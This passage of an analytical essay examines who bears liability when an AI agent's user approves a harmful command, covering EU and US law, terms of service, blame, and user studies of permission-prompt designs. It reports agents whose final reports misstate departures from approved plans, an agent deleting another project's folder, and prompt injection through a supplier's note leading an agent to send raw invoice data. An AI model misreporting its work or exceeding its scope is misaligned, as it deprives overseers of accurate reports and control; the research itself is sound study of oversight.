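In the European Union, an injured person may not need to prove carelessness. Under the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a manufacturer is liable if its product was defective and caused certain kinds of damage. Software counts as a product, including AI systems that people use through the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it as part of a business.

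The new product liability rules apply to products that come onto the market or into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). Companies update agents constantly, so it may be unclear whether an agent came out before or after that date. An older agent comes under the new rules if an update substantially modifies it, for example by changing how it performs in a way that increases the risk and that the original risk assessment didn't foresee. An update that lets a model approve commands that users used to approve might qualify.

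A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the manufacturer presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it, and what its intended users need. Two points in the preamble would help a victim of approval fatigue. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes mistakes that result from "a lack of concentration". The preamble's example is someone operating machinery, but the second point applies equally well to someone answering a sixty-first prompt.

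The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which might include its internal data on approvals. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court must also presume a defect if proving one would be excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is complex, and she shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption.

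Even so, Ines would probably get nothing for her database, because the directive doesn't cover data used for professional purposes. The table shows how the directive would probably treat several losses caused by a defective agent.

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Family photos with no backup | Yes, including the cost of recovering them |
| Family photos that the owner can restore free of charge | Usually nothing to compensate |
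| The workshop's booking database | No |
| A laptop used for work and at home, damaged beyond repair | Yes |
| A file used for work and at home | No |
| 2,000 euros sent to a fraudster | No, because the loss is purely financial |

Treating the laptop and the file differently looks odd. The reason given in the preamble for excluding the file is the risk of too many lawsuits. Ines's customers would have no stronger a claim, because the workshop used their details for professional purposes and a missed repair is mostly a financial loss. Ines could still sue under national contract or negligence law, which the directive leaves in place.

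If the injured person was also at fault, a court may reduce or refuse her compensation. The court can treat a careless click as foreseeable use when deciding whether the agent was defective, then count it against the user when setting the amount. Someone else's carelessness doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person. If Ines clicked "Yes" at home and a defective agent deleted her flatmate's photos, the flatmate could claim the full amount from the manufacturer, even if an attacker had caused the deletion by prompt injection. The manufacturer can't use its terms of service to exclude or limit this liability.

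### The maker's defences

A manufacturer in the EU is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence depends on what was generally known, so a manufacturer can't rely on not having read the research. Knowledge that emerges after release also counts while the product remains under the manufacturer's control, which for software usually means as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A manufacturer might have a good defence for an unfamiliar kind of prompt injection, but is unlikely to have one for users who stop reading prompts.

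Under the directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better one, or an update, comes out later. So the arrival of automated review doesn't by itself make older agents with approval prompts defective. American courts likewise tend to judge a design by what was feasible when the company sold the product.

A different defence is that users chose the risk. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), a reversing bus had injured a driver whose employer had declined an optional reversing alarm, partly because of the noise in its bus yard. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable for leaving the choice to the buyer. The buyer knew the product and the option well, the bus could be reasonably safe without the alarm in some circumstances, and the buyer was in a position to weigh the risks.

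That reasoning applies to a professional programmer who turns off the sandbox on a disposable machine, but it applies badly to Ines because she wasn't a professional and may not have known that her agent had safer settings. The defence would also be weak if the maker had hidden the safer setting or made the risky one the default.

In the United States, the hardest obstacle may be the economic loss rule. It generally prevents people from using negligence or product liability law to recover purely financial losses, and leaves those to contract law. An agent that overpays for tyres causes this kind of loss. Ines could argue that deleting her database damaged her property, but it isn't clear that courts would agree. If they didn't, she would have to rely on her contract with the maker, which may well limit how much she can claim.

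The rule has a sensible purpose. Without it, one software fault could expose a company to claims from everyone whose business suffered, however remotely. But an agent is much more likely to lose someone's money or files than to injure them. The maker of a negligently designed prompt could therefore foresee exactly the harm it causes and still not have to pay for it.

### The Reasonable Agent Standard

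Yao, a researcher at Stanford, proposes a standard of care specifically for agents. One of his examples is a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

Under Yao's Reasonable Agent Standard, developers would have four duties:

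- The agent must describe any high-risk action and get the user's confirmation first. High-risk actions are those that are irreversible, affect other people, involve significant money or have legal consequences.
- When the agent makes a recommendation that someone might rely on, it must show its sources and how uncertain it is.
- During long tasks, it must check from time to time that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
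- The developer or the company deploying the agent must keep tamper-evident records of commands, approvals and permissions.

A user's informed, specific choice to let an agent work autonomously could reduce their claim, but it wouldn't cover everything the agent does. For instance, permission to "send replies autonomously" wouldn't excuse a design that lets the agent publish false accusations about someone.

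The duty to keep records is probably the most useful of the four. A developer controls most of the evidence about what its agent did, so Yao would let courts draw conclusions against the developer if the logs are missing or selective. He also makes a good case for tying confirmation to legal and financial consequences, since prompts in current products mostly cover technical steps. Anthropic's data suggest that a prompt limited to irreversible actions would rarely appear.

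But his list of high-risk actions is much broader than that. Nearly every email affects another person, so an agent that handles someone's correspondence could ask for confirmation all day, and its user would soon stop reading the prompts.

Yao considers his standard easy to audit because a court can check whether a developer built the required features. Relying on that check is also the standard's main weakness. Ines's agent would pass a simple feature check for the first duty because it described its planned action and waited for her to confirm it. But an agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy may not recognise the action as high-risk. The third duty might have helped if it had required the agent to verify which database it was about to change, but Yao leaves developers a wide choice of checks.

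He acknowledges that users may become habituated to confirmations and calls for experiments to test whether confirmations work. A stronger standard would make such experiments part of the developer's duty, as the FDA recommends for medical devices. Before calling a prompt a safeguard, the developer would have to show that representative users still reject dangerous requests after answering a realistic number of harmless ones.

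## Do approval prompts shift responsibility onto users?

Users will approve some dangerous commands even when the prompt is well tested, and the log will record their approval. Whether this makes them responsible depends partly on the kind of responsibility. A person can be to blame for a loss or owe money for it, and often only one of these is true. For example, if a dog breaks a neighbour's window, its owner may have to pay even if the owner did nothing wrong.

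### Blame and ignorance

Philosophers since Aristotle have usually held that people are to blame for something only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about what they were doing. Ines had some control, because she could have stopped the command by answering "No". But she didn't know that it would empty her live database, so she is to blame for the loss only if her ignorance was her own fault.

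Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) divides such cases into two steps. In the first, which Smith calls a benighting act, a person fails to learn something or makes it harder to learn. In the second, that ignorance leads the person to do something wrong without realising it. One of Smith's examples is a doctor who doesn't read a medical journal and then treats a premature baby with a concentration of oxygen that the journal had linked to eye damage. The doctor's ignorance is culpable only if the failure to read the journal was culpable.

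Reading the sixty-first prompt properly wouldn't have revealed the live database to Ines, and nothing gave her a reason to open the script. So although her inattention is the obvious candidate for her benighting act, it didn't cause the ignorance that led to the damage, even if it was careless.

If Ines is to blame for something, it is more likely for her earlier choices than for the click. She built the booking system, left an old setting that connected its tests to live data, and kept no recent backup. Anyone who runs a business knows that computers lose data, with or without an agent.

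Reading the prompt would have saved Ines if it had said plainly that the command would empty the live database. Philosophers disagree about whether she would then be to blame for a lapse of attention she didn't choose. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen trace blame for ignorance back to an earlier choice that the person knew was wrong. Ines may never have made such a choice, unless she noticed around the twentieth prompt that she had stopped reading and carried on anyway. George Sher thinks people can be to blame for lapses they didn't choose. In his best-known example, a woman collecting her children from school is distracted by a problem there and forgets the dog in her hot car. Most people would blame her, so Sher's view fits ordinary judgement better. But her case differs from Ines's, because her attention hadn't been worn down by sixty prompts in one afternoon.

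Smith also asks whether the doctor who harms a baby is more to blame than a colleague who skipped the same journal but never had such a patient. Nearly everyone who uses an agent has approved something without reading it, and most of them lost nothing. If approving without reading is wrong, Ines seems no more to blame than they are, although she is the one who has to compensate customers.

### The nearest human

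The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the nearest human can similarly absorb blame, protecting the technology and the companies behind it.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open and was letting out cooling water, but the control panel suggested it was closed because the indicator showed only that the system had sent a signal to close it. Much of the blame still fell on the operators. "Prepare the test data" likewise described the agent's aim rather than the result.

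The person in the crumple zone may be partly at fault. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for doing too little about drivers' tendency to stop watching a car that mostly drives itself. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

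One reply is that Ines had more choice than a plant operator, who has to work in whatever control room the employer provides. She chose the agent, decided what it could reach and expected it to save her hours of work. It seems fair that someone who benefits from a tool should also bear some of its risks, especially as Ines knew best what her data was worth.

This is a good argument for making Ines bear the risks she could foresee when she chose the agent, such as a wasted afternoon or a failed test. It is weaker for dangers the maker understood much better than she did. The maker also profits from the agent and can spread the losses from a rare disaster over all its users, while Ines has to bear her whole loss at once. The argument doesn't apply to her customers, who didn't choose the agent and gained at most a better booking page.

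### The terms of service

The terms that users accept when they open an account generally make them responsible for evaluating an agent's output and for the consequences of using it. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) examined these terms by comparing the documentation for four programming agents with 18 policy documents from seven companies. The study first appeared in August and has not been peer reviewed.

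For example, clause 1.4 of the *Terms of Service* for Cursor, Anysphere's programming tool, makes users responsible for evaluating its suggestions and "bearing all risks" of using them. Anysphere added the wording about risks in June 2025, as Schneider reported in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (2025). Under clause 1.7, anyone who enables a feature that runs code without asking assumes all the risks, expressly including data loss, and must ensure suitable safeguards, testing and monitoring.

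Farrag and Saber point out that Cursor can also approve low-risk code changes itself, up to a limit the user sets once. Clause 1.4 still makes the user responsible for evaluating those changes, which is consistent with how people usually stay responsible for a job they delegate. But nothing in the documentation Farrag and Saber read shows that Cursor's approval would look different from a person's.

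OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for the actions that "dots and related agentic features" take on their behalf and for any transactions. Users must also provide oversight that suits the task and its potential consequences, which includes reviewing actions. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to terms, dates the section on these features to 30 September. The section doesn't mention Codex by name.

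Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for "all Actions", and so do the terms of Anthropic's Irish company. They also tell users not to rely on an action without independently confirming its accuracy. That instruction is hard to follow when an action can't be undone. Ines could have confirmed what the script did after it ran, but by then the database was gone. To check beforehand, she would have had to study the script, which is the kind of work she was using an agent to avoid.

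None of these clauses makes the user's responsibility depend on an approval prompt. Under terms like these, Ines would have been just as responsible for the command if the agent had run it without a prompt, though her click gives the maker evidence that she approved it.

The terms also limit what a user can recover. Anysphere and Anthropic both cap their liability at the user's last six months of fees or $100, whichever is greater. If Ines paid $20 a month, she could recover at most $120 for four months of work. Anthropic's terms require users to cover its losses from claims that arise from their use of the service or from the service's actions. Anysphere's clause is narrower and mainly covers misuse, breaches of the terms or the law, and claims about material the user supplied.

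The duty to check output doesn't always fall on those best able to do it. GitHub's terms expressly require individual users to review, test and validate output. Farrag and Saber found no such duty in the three documents they searched that cover customers with volume licences, though these customers are more likely to employ people who could do the checking. They may still have a duty under general law.

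### What the terms can't do

Even if a user has validly accepted the terms, a court can refuse to enforce some of them. American courts won't enforce an unconscionable term, which usually means one that is very one-sided and that the weaker party had no real chance to negotiate. Standard software terms easily meet the condition about negotiation, but someone like Ines would find it harder to show that they are one-sided enough. American sales law presumes that it is unconscionable to exclude damages for injuries caused by consumer goods, but it makes no such presumption about commercial losses. Many states also refuse to let a company exclude liability for gross negligence, though to use that rule she might have to show that the maker's design was far worse than careless.

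European consumers have more protection. Under a 1993 EU directive, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes those that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when a business performs badly. The directive would help someone who uses an agent to sort family photos, but not Ines, who was using hers for business.

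If English law applied, she could rely on the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, which protects businesses too. Under the Act, a company can exclude liability for negligently damaging property only as far as is reasonable. Agreeing to such a term, or knowing about it, doesn't by itself show that someone voluntarily accepted the risk. It would be strange for a court to find that she accepted a risk by routinely clicking a prompt that didn't mention any. But a foreign maker may be able to avoid the Act by choosing another country's law for its contract.

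Ines's customers never accepted the agent's terms, so those terms can't take away their claims. But if they sued the maker and won, a clause like Anthropic's could let the maker demand that Ines repay what it paid them.

In *Adhesive Terms and Liability for AI Agents*, Kim proposes a way to decide how far courts should enforce take-it-or-leave-it terms. A court would first separate terms that assert the company's property rights from those that reduce rights the user already has, then identify the nature and cause of the harm. The terms asserting property rights would apply to harm suffered by users. For harm to third parties, Kim would apply strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. Companies could still set codes of conduct for how people use their products.

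A ban on using an agent to break into other people's computers is a code of conduct. A clause that makes Ines responsible for everything the agent does looks more like an attempt to reduce her rights, so under Kim's approach she could probably still sue for negligence. Her customers wouldn't have to prove negligence. One drawback is that a maker might have to compensate third parties even when its user ignored a clear warning. Letting the maker recover part of the money from a careless user would reduce that problem, as long as a court, not the maker's terms, decided how much.

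Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, also favour strict or no-fault schemes, organised by enterprise and sector, because they argue that human and machine contributions to an outcome are often impossible to separate. In Ines's case the contributions seem separable, since a good log would record that the agent chose the command and wrote the description, and that Ines approved it. The difficulty is deciding how much her approval should count.

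### A logged approval in court

Courts usually decide this through comparative fault. In most American states, an injured person gets nothing if her share of the fault passes a threshold of about half. Others, including California and New York, have no threshold. A few, including Maryland and Virginia, still generally refuse compensation to anyone whose negligence contributed even slightly to the loss.

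The maker would first point to the log, which shows that somebody using Ines's account approved this command. But a careless click reduces her damages only if more care would have prevented the loss, which is doubtful here. The missing backup would be a stronger argument for the maker.

The log also doesn't show that the user checked anything. Farrag and Saber found no mention, in the documentation they studied, of a record that a user had carried out the checks the terms require. GitHub's audit log records that someone submitted a review of a code change, but its listed fields don't include whether the person approved the change or only commented on it. These findings concern what companies document, which may differ from what their software stores. Other readers refuted five of the study's eight claims that a particular control or record was undocumented.

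Ines's lawyers should therefore ask for the record of the whole session. Sixty approvals of harmless commands in one afternoon, together with the research on habituation, would make the sixty-first approval look predictable. They would also need the exact wording on the screen, which the log may not include. If the wording mentioned the live database, it would help the maker instead.

The timing could help either side. A click after one second suggests that she didn't read the prompt. But if the software had recorded her answering the previous forty just as fast, her lawyers could ask why it kept showing her the same kind of prompt. They could also argue that she was under pressure if the prompt disappeared after a few seconds. They couldn't argue that about Claude Code, which waits until the user answers.

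Evidence of how other users respond to the prompt might matter most. If nearly everyone approves the same prompt after sixty harmless ones, it is hard to call Ines unusually careless. Common behaviour can still be unreasonable, but jurors who would have clicked "Yes" themselves may hesitate to call it that.

A user with a claim would have to act quickly, because logs expire. Farrag and Saber report that GitHub keeps its audit log of reviews for 180 days. Anysphere's terms give users a year to bring a claim under US federal law, so someone who approved an agent's changes on GitHub and sued in the tenth month might find that the log entry was gone.

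### Dividing Ines's loss

Suppose Ines's own loss is worth 12,000 euros and her customers lose 3,000 euros in deposits and missed repairs. Suppose also that the court allows compensation for lost data and applies comparative fault without a threshold. The amounts and percentages below are invented.

In the first version, everything happens as in the original story. The court puts 25% of the fault on Ines, for keeping no backup and leaving the tests connected to live data. It puts 75% on the maker, because the agent could have checked which database it was about to empty.

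In the second version, the prompt reads "This will empty the live database". It is only the third prompt of the day, and Ines has switched off the agent's automatic backups. The court assigns 80% of the fault to her. It assigns the other 20% to the maker because emptying a database took the same keystroke as creating a folder.

| Loss (euros) | Vague prompt | Clear prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ines's own 12,000 | Ines 3,000, maker 9,000 | Ines 9,600, maker 2,400 |
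| Her customers' 3,000 | Ines 750, maker 2,250 | Ines 2,400, maker 600 |
| Total without the maker's terms | Ines 3,750, maker 11,250 | Ines 12,000, maker 3,000 |
| Total with a cap of 120 and a clause making Ines cover customers' claims | Ines 14,880, maker 120 | Ines 14,880, maker 120 |

In a state with a threshold, Ines would recover nothing for her own loss in the second version. Her customers could still bring claims, because her carelessness wouldn't count against them. Some legal systems would let them collect the full 3,000 euros from either Ines or the maker, and whoever paid could then recover a share from the other. They would probably go to Ines first, since they dealt with her. If the economic loss rule blocked their claim against the maker, she would probably have to pay the full amount.

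In the last row, where a court enforces the terms, the maker pays 120 euros with either prompt. Without the terms, the vague prompt costs the maker 8,250 euros more than the clear one, which gives it a reason to write a better prompt.

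## Which forms of approval give users more control?

A new design for a permission prompt might help users catch more bad actions, help them understand what they are approving, or only make them feel more in control. The feeling of control is the easiest of these to measure, because researchers only have to ask users about it, but it is a poor guide to whether users catch bad actions.

### Three ways to supervise a simulated agent

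*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the most direct comparison of approval designs. In August 2026, 113 Americans who didn't work in the software industry each supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its tasks and seven went beyond them, including reading the user's private messages, posting publicly that the user was travelling, and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

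One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. For a second group of 44, a model let eight actions run and left the participant to decide on the other ten, including all seven excess actions. A third group of 35 first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. Five harmless actions fit none of these categories and ran without a prompt.

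| Design | Excess actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 |
| Model review, with some actions passed to the user | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 |
| Rules set in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 |

The rules did worst mainly because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and then approved 133 of the 199 excess actions they were asked about (67%). People who had to approve every action approved the same seven excess actions only 40% of the time. All the actions that read private information were excess, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking anything the task needed, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

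Some of the gap between 67% and 40% is a selection effect, because anyone wary of a kind of action could choose "never" and not see prompts for it. But when all excess actions are counted, whichever rule applied, 60% ran under the rules and 40% ran when people approved each action, so selection can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps people who had chosen "ask" felt they had already dealt with the danger, but Yan didn't test this.

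The experiment has serious limits. Nobody's money or messages were at risk, so a careless approval had no consequences. The groups were small, and only the gap between setting rules and approving every action remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The six-point gap between approving every action and model review could easily be due to chance. Yan also continued recruiting for the rules group alone, so 19 of its 35 members joined after random assignment had ended. Among the first 94 participants, the gap between setting rules and approving every action was 25 points instead of 20, but only 16 of them had set rules.

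The label "excess" is also debatable, because one of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which nearly everyone approved and many travellers would welcome. Even without that call, people who had set rules still approved more of the remaining requests (61%) than people who were asked to approve each action (32%).

The 59.6% is far higher than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped. But Yan's participants read plain descriptions that included details such as the recipient or the amount, and seven of the 18 actions they reviewed were excess. Someone who sees one bad request in several hundred would probably do worse.

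In the model-review group, the model referred every excess action to participants, who approved 46% of them. If it had instead refused all ten actions that it referred, it would have blocked every excess action, but also three of the eleven necessary ones. Participants reported high control in all three designs, so their ratings can't be used to judge which one protected them better.

### Permissions with boundaries

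Yan's categories were so broad that "never send anything" would also have stopped useful messages. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a program that offers narrower standing permissions. If an agent tries to look up prices, for example, the user can allow searches within one folder instead of everywhere.

ConLeash describes each tool call by where its data comes from, where the result goes, how sensitive the data is, and what the call does, such as reading or deleting. A later call runs without a prompt only if it stays within an earlier permission on all four counts. Users can also write prohibitions in ordinary language, such as never sending files from outside a project folder, and no later click can override them. A language model classifies each call, and fixed logical rules then determine the outcome.

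In a study published in May 2026, 16 people tried both ConLeash and ordinary prompts with "allow", "deny" and "always allow". They chose a standing permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts. ConLeash approved 41.9% of calls based on earlier answers. Fifteen of the 16 people preferred it. Participants also rated it higher for how well they understood what they were authorising (a median of 5 out of 5, against 4) and for their confidence that later actions would stay within what they intended (5 against 3).

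Those ratings show that participants felt comfortable, but Li and colleagues didn't test whether they understood the permissions better. They also don't report how often participants refused when ConLeash flagged a call outside the limits. Yan's results give reason to worry that people may simply approve the calls that come back to them. One of the researchers also moderated every session by video call, which may have led participants to rate the new design more favorably.

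The evidence about the software is better. In 50 recorded sessions by six developers, ConLeash flagged 278 of the 291 calls that crossed an earlier boundary, while an ordinary "always allow" flagged none. Li and colleagues labelled the crossings using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary, which favours the tool. Classifying a call took almost five seconds unless ConLeash had prepared the answer in advance.

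The prohibitions may be the most useful part, because users decide what to forbid before they are tired. ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 that participants wrote, and the other three were too vague, such as "don't touch my photos". Ines could have forbidden any change to her live database, but `npm run setup` doesn't mention a database, so ConLeash might not have detected that the command broke her rule.

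### Prompts that state the consequence

Changing a prompt's appearance holds people's attention longer, but Ines needed a fact that wasn't on the screen. In November 2026, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested prompts that supply such facts (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*).

In one example, a user asks an agent to check some invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A prompt injection in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, so the problem is visible only to someone who connects the attachment to the earlier copying step.

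The interface keeps its own record of which files came from which. It displays the user's original restriction, the exact file and recipient, and a note that the file was built from raw invoice rows. The user then judges whether sending the file breaks the restriction.

Hossain and colleagues assigned 80 unpaid volunteers to four interfaces, 20 to each. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, six of which broke the user's restrictions.

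| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 |
| The restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 |

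This is the best evidence that a different prompt can improve both detection and understanding, because the researchers tested comprehension instead of asking people how well they understood. Nearly three quarters of the drop in unsafe approvals came from adding information. The sentence about the consequence may have reduced them further or had no effect, since the estimate after statistical adjustment ranged from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The sentence made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with either the log or the sentence.

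The fullest prompt took people about twice as long as the shortest. At those rates, Ines's sixty-one prompts would have taken 34 minutes instead of 17, and she would probably have stopped reading long before the end. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which also gave people a good reason to keep checking. The fullest design therefore suits prompts that appear rarely.

The summary sentence is only as reliable as the monitoring program that writes it. In a separate test, the program recognised 107 of 120 violations, and a user who trusts its summaries may be worse off when it misses one. When the researchers also let the program block actions itself, unauthorised actions by one agent fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks, while the number of legitimate tasks the agent completed fell only from 104 to 100 out of 120.

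### Approving a plan

Users reject Claude Code's plans much more often than its permission prompts, though not necessarily because they catch more dangerous steps. A plan probably does help users understand what the agent is trying to do.

Approving a plan covers what an agent does only if the agent follows the plan. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared logs of programming agents' actions with what the agents wrote before and after working. The final reports mentioned about one action in eleven. In the 2,646 sessions with a clear plan, the further an agent had departed from it, the more its report moved back towards the plan. Someone who approves a plan and reads only the report may therefore get the least warning when the agent has departed furthest from the plan. Most of the sessions involved a single product, so other agents may behave differently.

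An agent can also write a bad plan because it hasn't looked around enough. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests that the user first approve a limited exploration, then a plan based on what the agent finds. Later actions would need no further prompt if they stayed within the approved decision. With this approach, Ines's agent might have read the old settings file before it proposed anything. This is still a research direction, not a tested product.

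Plans are also easier to change than single commands, since a comment added to "Yes" in Claude Code comes too late to affect the command. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some toolkits let users edit an action's details before approving it, so a conditional "yes" can change what the agent does.

### Saving the prompt for what can't be undone

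Another way to keep prompts rare is to reserve them for serious steps. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computing jobs, agents can read logs and documentation freely. In the default mode, submitting a job always requires approval, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

It is harder to say in general which steps are serious. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026), who work at a small company in Singapore, sorted 536 tools into five classes by how far someone could reverse their effects. They then replayed recorded agent sessions to see where different rules would have produced a permission prompt. The table covers 1,209 harmless sessions and 29 attacks in which they could identify the harmful action.

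| When the software asks | Prompts in harmless sessions | Attacks that trigger a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before any action that changes something | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| Before actions that are hard to reverse | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |
| Only before the most severe actions | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |

A rule based on reversibility produced no fewer prompts than the simple rule of asking before every change. It prompted users before eleven more attacks, all because it treated a web request as a possible leak once the agent had read some data. Under either rule, most of the 8,761 actions in the harmless sessions would still run without a prompt. Nobody answered these prompts, so the replay can't show whether users would have refused.

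The classes are also uncertain. When Sufi reviewed a sample with help from an AI model, his ratings matched the draft for only 75 of 148 tools. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) lists it as an open question how an agent can recognise a consequential action that the user hasn't specified in advance. Ines's agent would have failed to recognise one, because it mistook the live database for a test copy.

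*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a middle tier in which the agent acts and notifies the user without pausing for approval. It also suggests letting software learn from past approvals which actions no longer need a prompt, the practice Salerno and colleagues warned against.

### Undo

An undo button lets people change their minds once they can see the result, though it doesn't help them understand or detect a bad action beforehand. For a user who can't read scripts, it may be more useful than another chance to refuse.

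Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring something exactly. There must be a complete record of the earlier state, the user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and nobody outside may have seen or acted on the change. A sent email fails the third condition even if the sender can delete it. With a recent backup, Ines's database would probably meet all three at first. But if a customer booked a repair after the deletion, restoring the whole backup would erase that booking. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, undoing an agent's change could also erase work that someone had added later.

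Few systems give users much control of this kind. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found that the rarest capability was reversing an agent's past decisions, and that even fewer systems could reverse outside effects such as payments.

Users also have to notice that something is wrong. Ines would soon notice that all her bookings were gone, but she might not notice for months if an agent had changed a few prices. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the output but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed the defects. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied widely. A clearer display doesn't necessarily fix this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a redesigned record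 of an agent's steps raised people's confidence, especially when they were wrong.

### Requiring a reason

A prompt could ask the user to give a reason before approving. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a stricter design that makes people answer questions about highlighted parts of AI-written code before they can use it.

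The evidence on such measures is mixed. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), making people commit to a judgement first has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have, at least in one-off decisions. But three measures of this kind failed in a study of 373 people who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence with AI recommendations. These experiments concerned advice, so people approving an agent's actions may respond differently.

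What a permission prompt asks probably matters more than how much effort it takes to answer. If the software had asked Ines why she wanted to run the command, she could have copied the agent's own description, "to prepare the test data". "Which database will this change?" would have been much more useful, because she would have had to find out. But if the software had asked her that sixty times, she would have switched to bypass mode.

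The table sets out what each design seems to improve.

| Design | Detection | Understanding | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules set in advance | Worse in Yan's test, because most rules said "ask" | Not reliably better | No clear gain |
| Permissions with boundaries | Better by the software, unknown for users | Better by users' own account | Better |
| Stated consequences | Better, mostly because of added information | Better on a test | More effort than a short prompt |
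| Plan approval | More objections, but not necessarily to dangers | Probably better about aims | Probably better, with fewer decisions |
| Prompts for irreversible acts | Prompts at more attacks, refusals unknown | No direct effect | Fewer prompts than asking every time |
| Undo | No direct effect, but less lasting damage | No direct effect | Probably better, sometimes falsely |
| Requiring a reason | Mixed results | Possibly better | Probably worse |

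### One authorisation instead of sixty

In Anthropic's test, automated review stopped many more dangerous commands than people did, but it also changes what the user agrees to. If Ines works in auto mode, she gives one broad authorisation instead of answering sixty-one questions about particular commands. She roughly agrees to let the agent do whatever the job needs unless the reviewing model blocks it.

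Ines loses less control by this than a careful expert who reads every command would, because she gave most of her sixty-one approvals with little understanding or thought. One broad authorisation can even be better informed than many separate approvals. Ines couldn't judge `npm run setup`, but she could understand that the reviewer let through about one in nine clearly dangerous commands in a test, and decide whether to take that risk with her only copy of the bookings. If she went ahead, she would have accepted the risk of losing them, but not the loss itself.

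That argument assumes Ines made a decision. When automated review is the default, a new user may start working without knowing there was anything to decide. Keeping a default is weak evidence that someone chose it, as the CJEU reasoned about the pre-ticked box in *Planet49*. Her answer to a single plain question when she first opened the agent would be better evidence, and it would take her one click.

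Preventing harm is also different from keeping an agent within what the user allowed. When Li and colleagues replayed their 50 recorded sessions through Claude Code's auto mode, it stopped only 6 of the 291 calls that crossed a boundary. In one session, an agent with permission to work on one project deleted a folder belonging to another, and auto mode approved the deletion as an ordinary file operation. Li and colleagues don't regard this as a defect, because they think auto mode is meant to check whether an action is dangerous in itself. Anthropic says the reviewing model also takes into account what the user agreed to, so auto mode may stop more of these calls in normal use.

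Software could instead try to predict what the user would permit. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share in various situations. Their model learned from each person's answers and those of similar people, and it predicted further answers with 85.1% accuracy. If consent is a state of mind, a good prediction is evidence of it, and perhaps better evidence than a habitual click. But if consent has to be expressed, the user hasn't given it, even if she probably would have. The model also learned from answers people gave in a study, whereas a model trained on Ines's sixty quick approvals would mostly learn that she clicks "Yes".

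Users can still make a few narrow decisions when review is automated. At the start of the afternoon, while she is still paying attention, Ines could authorise the job broadly but prohibit one thing, such as changing the live database. That rule would reflect her wishes better than any of her later clicks, but the software would still have to work out which database was live.
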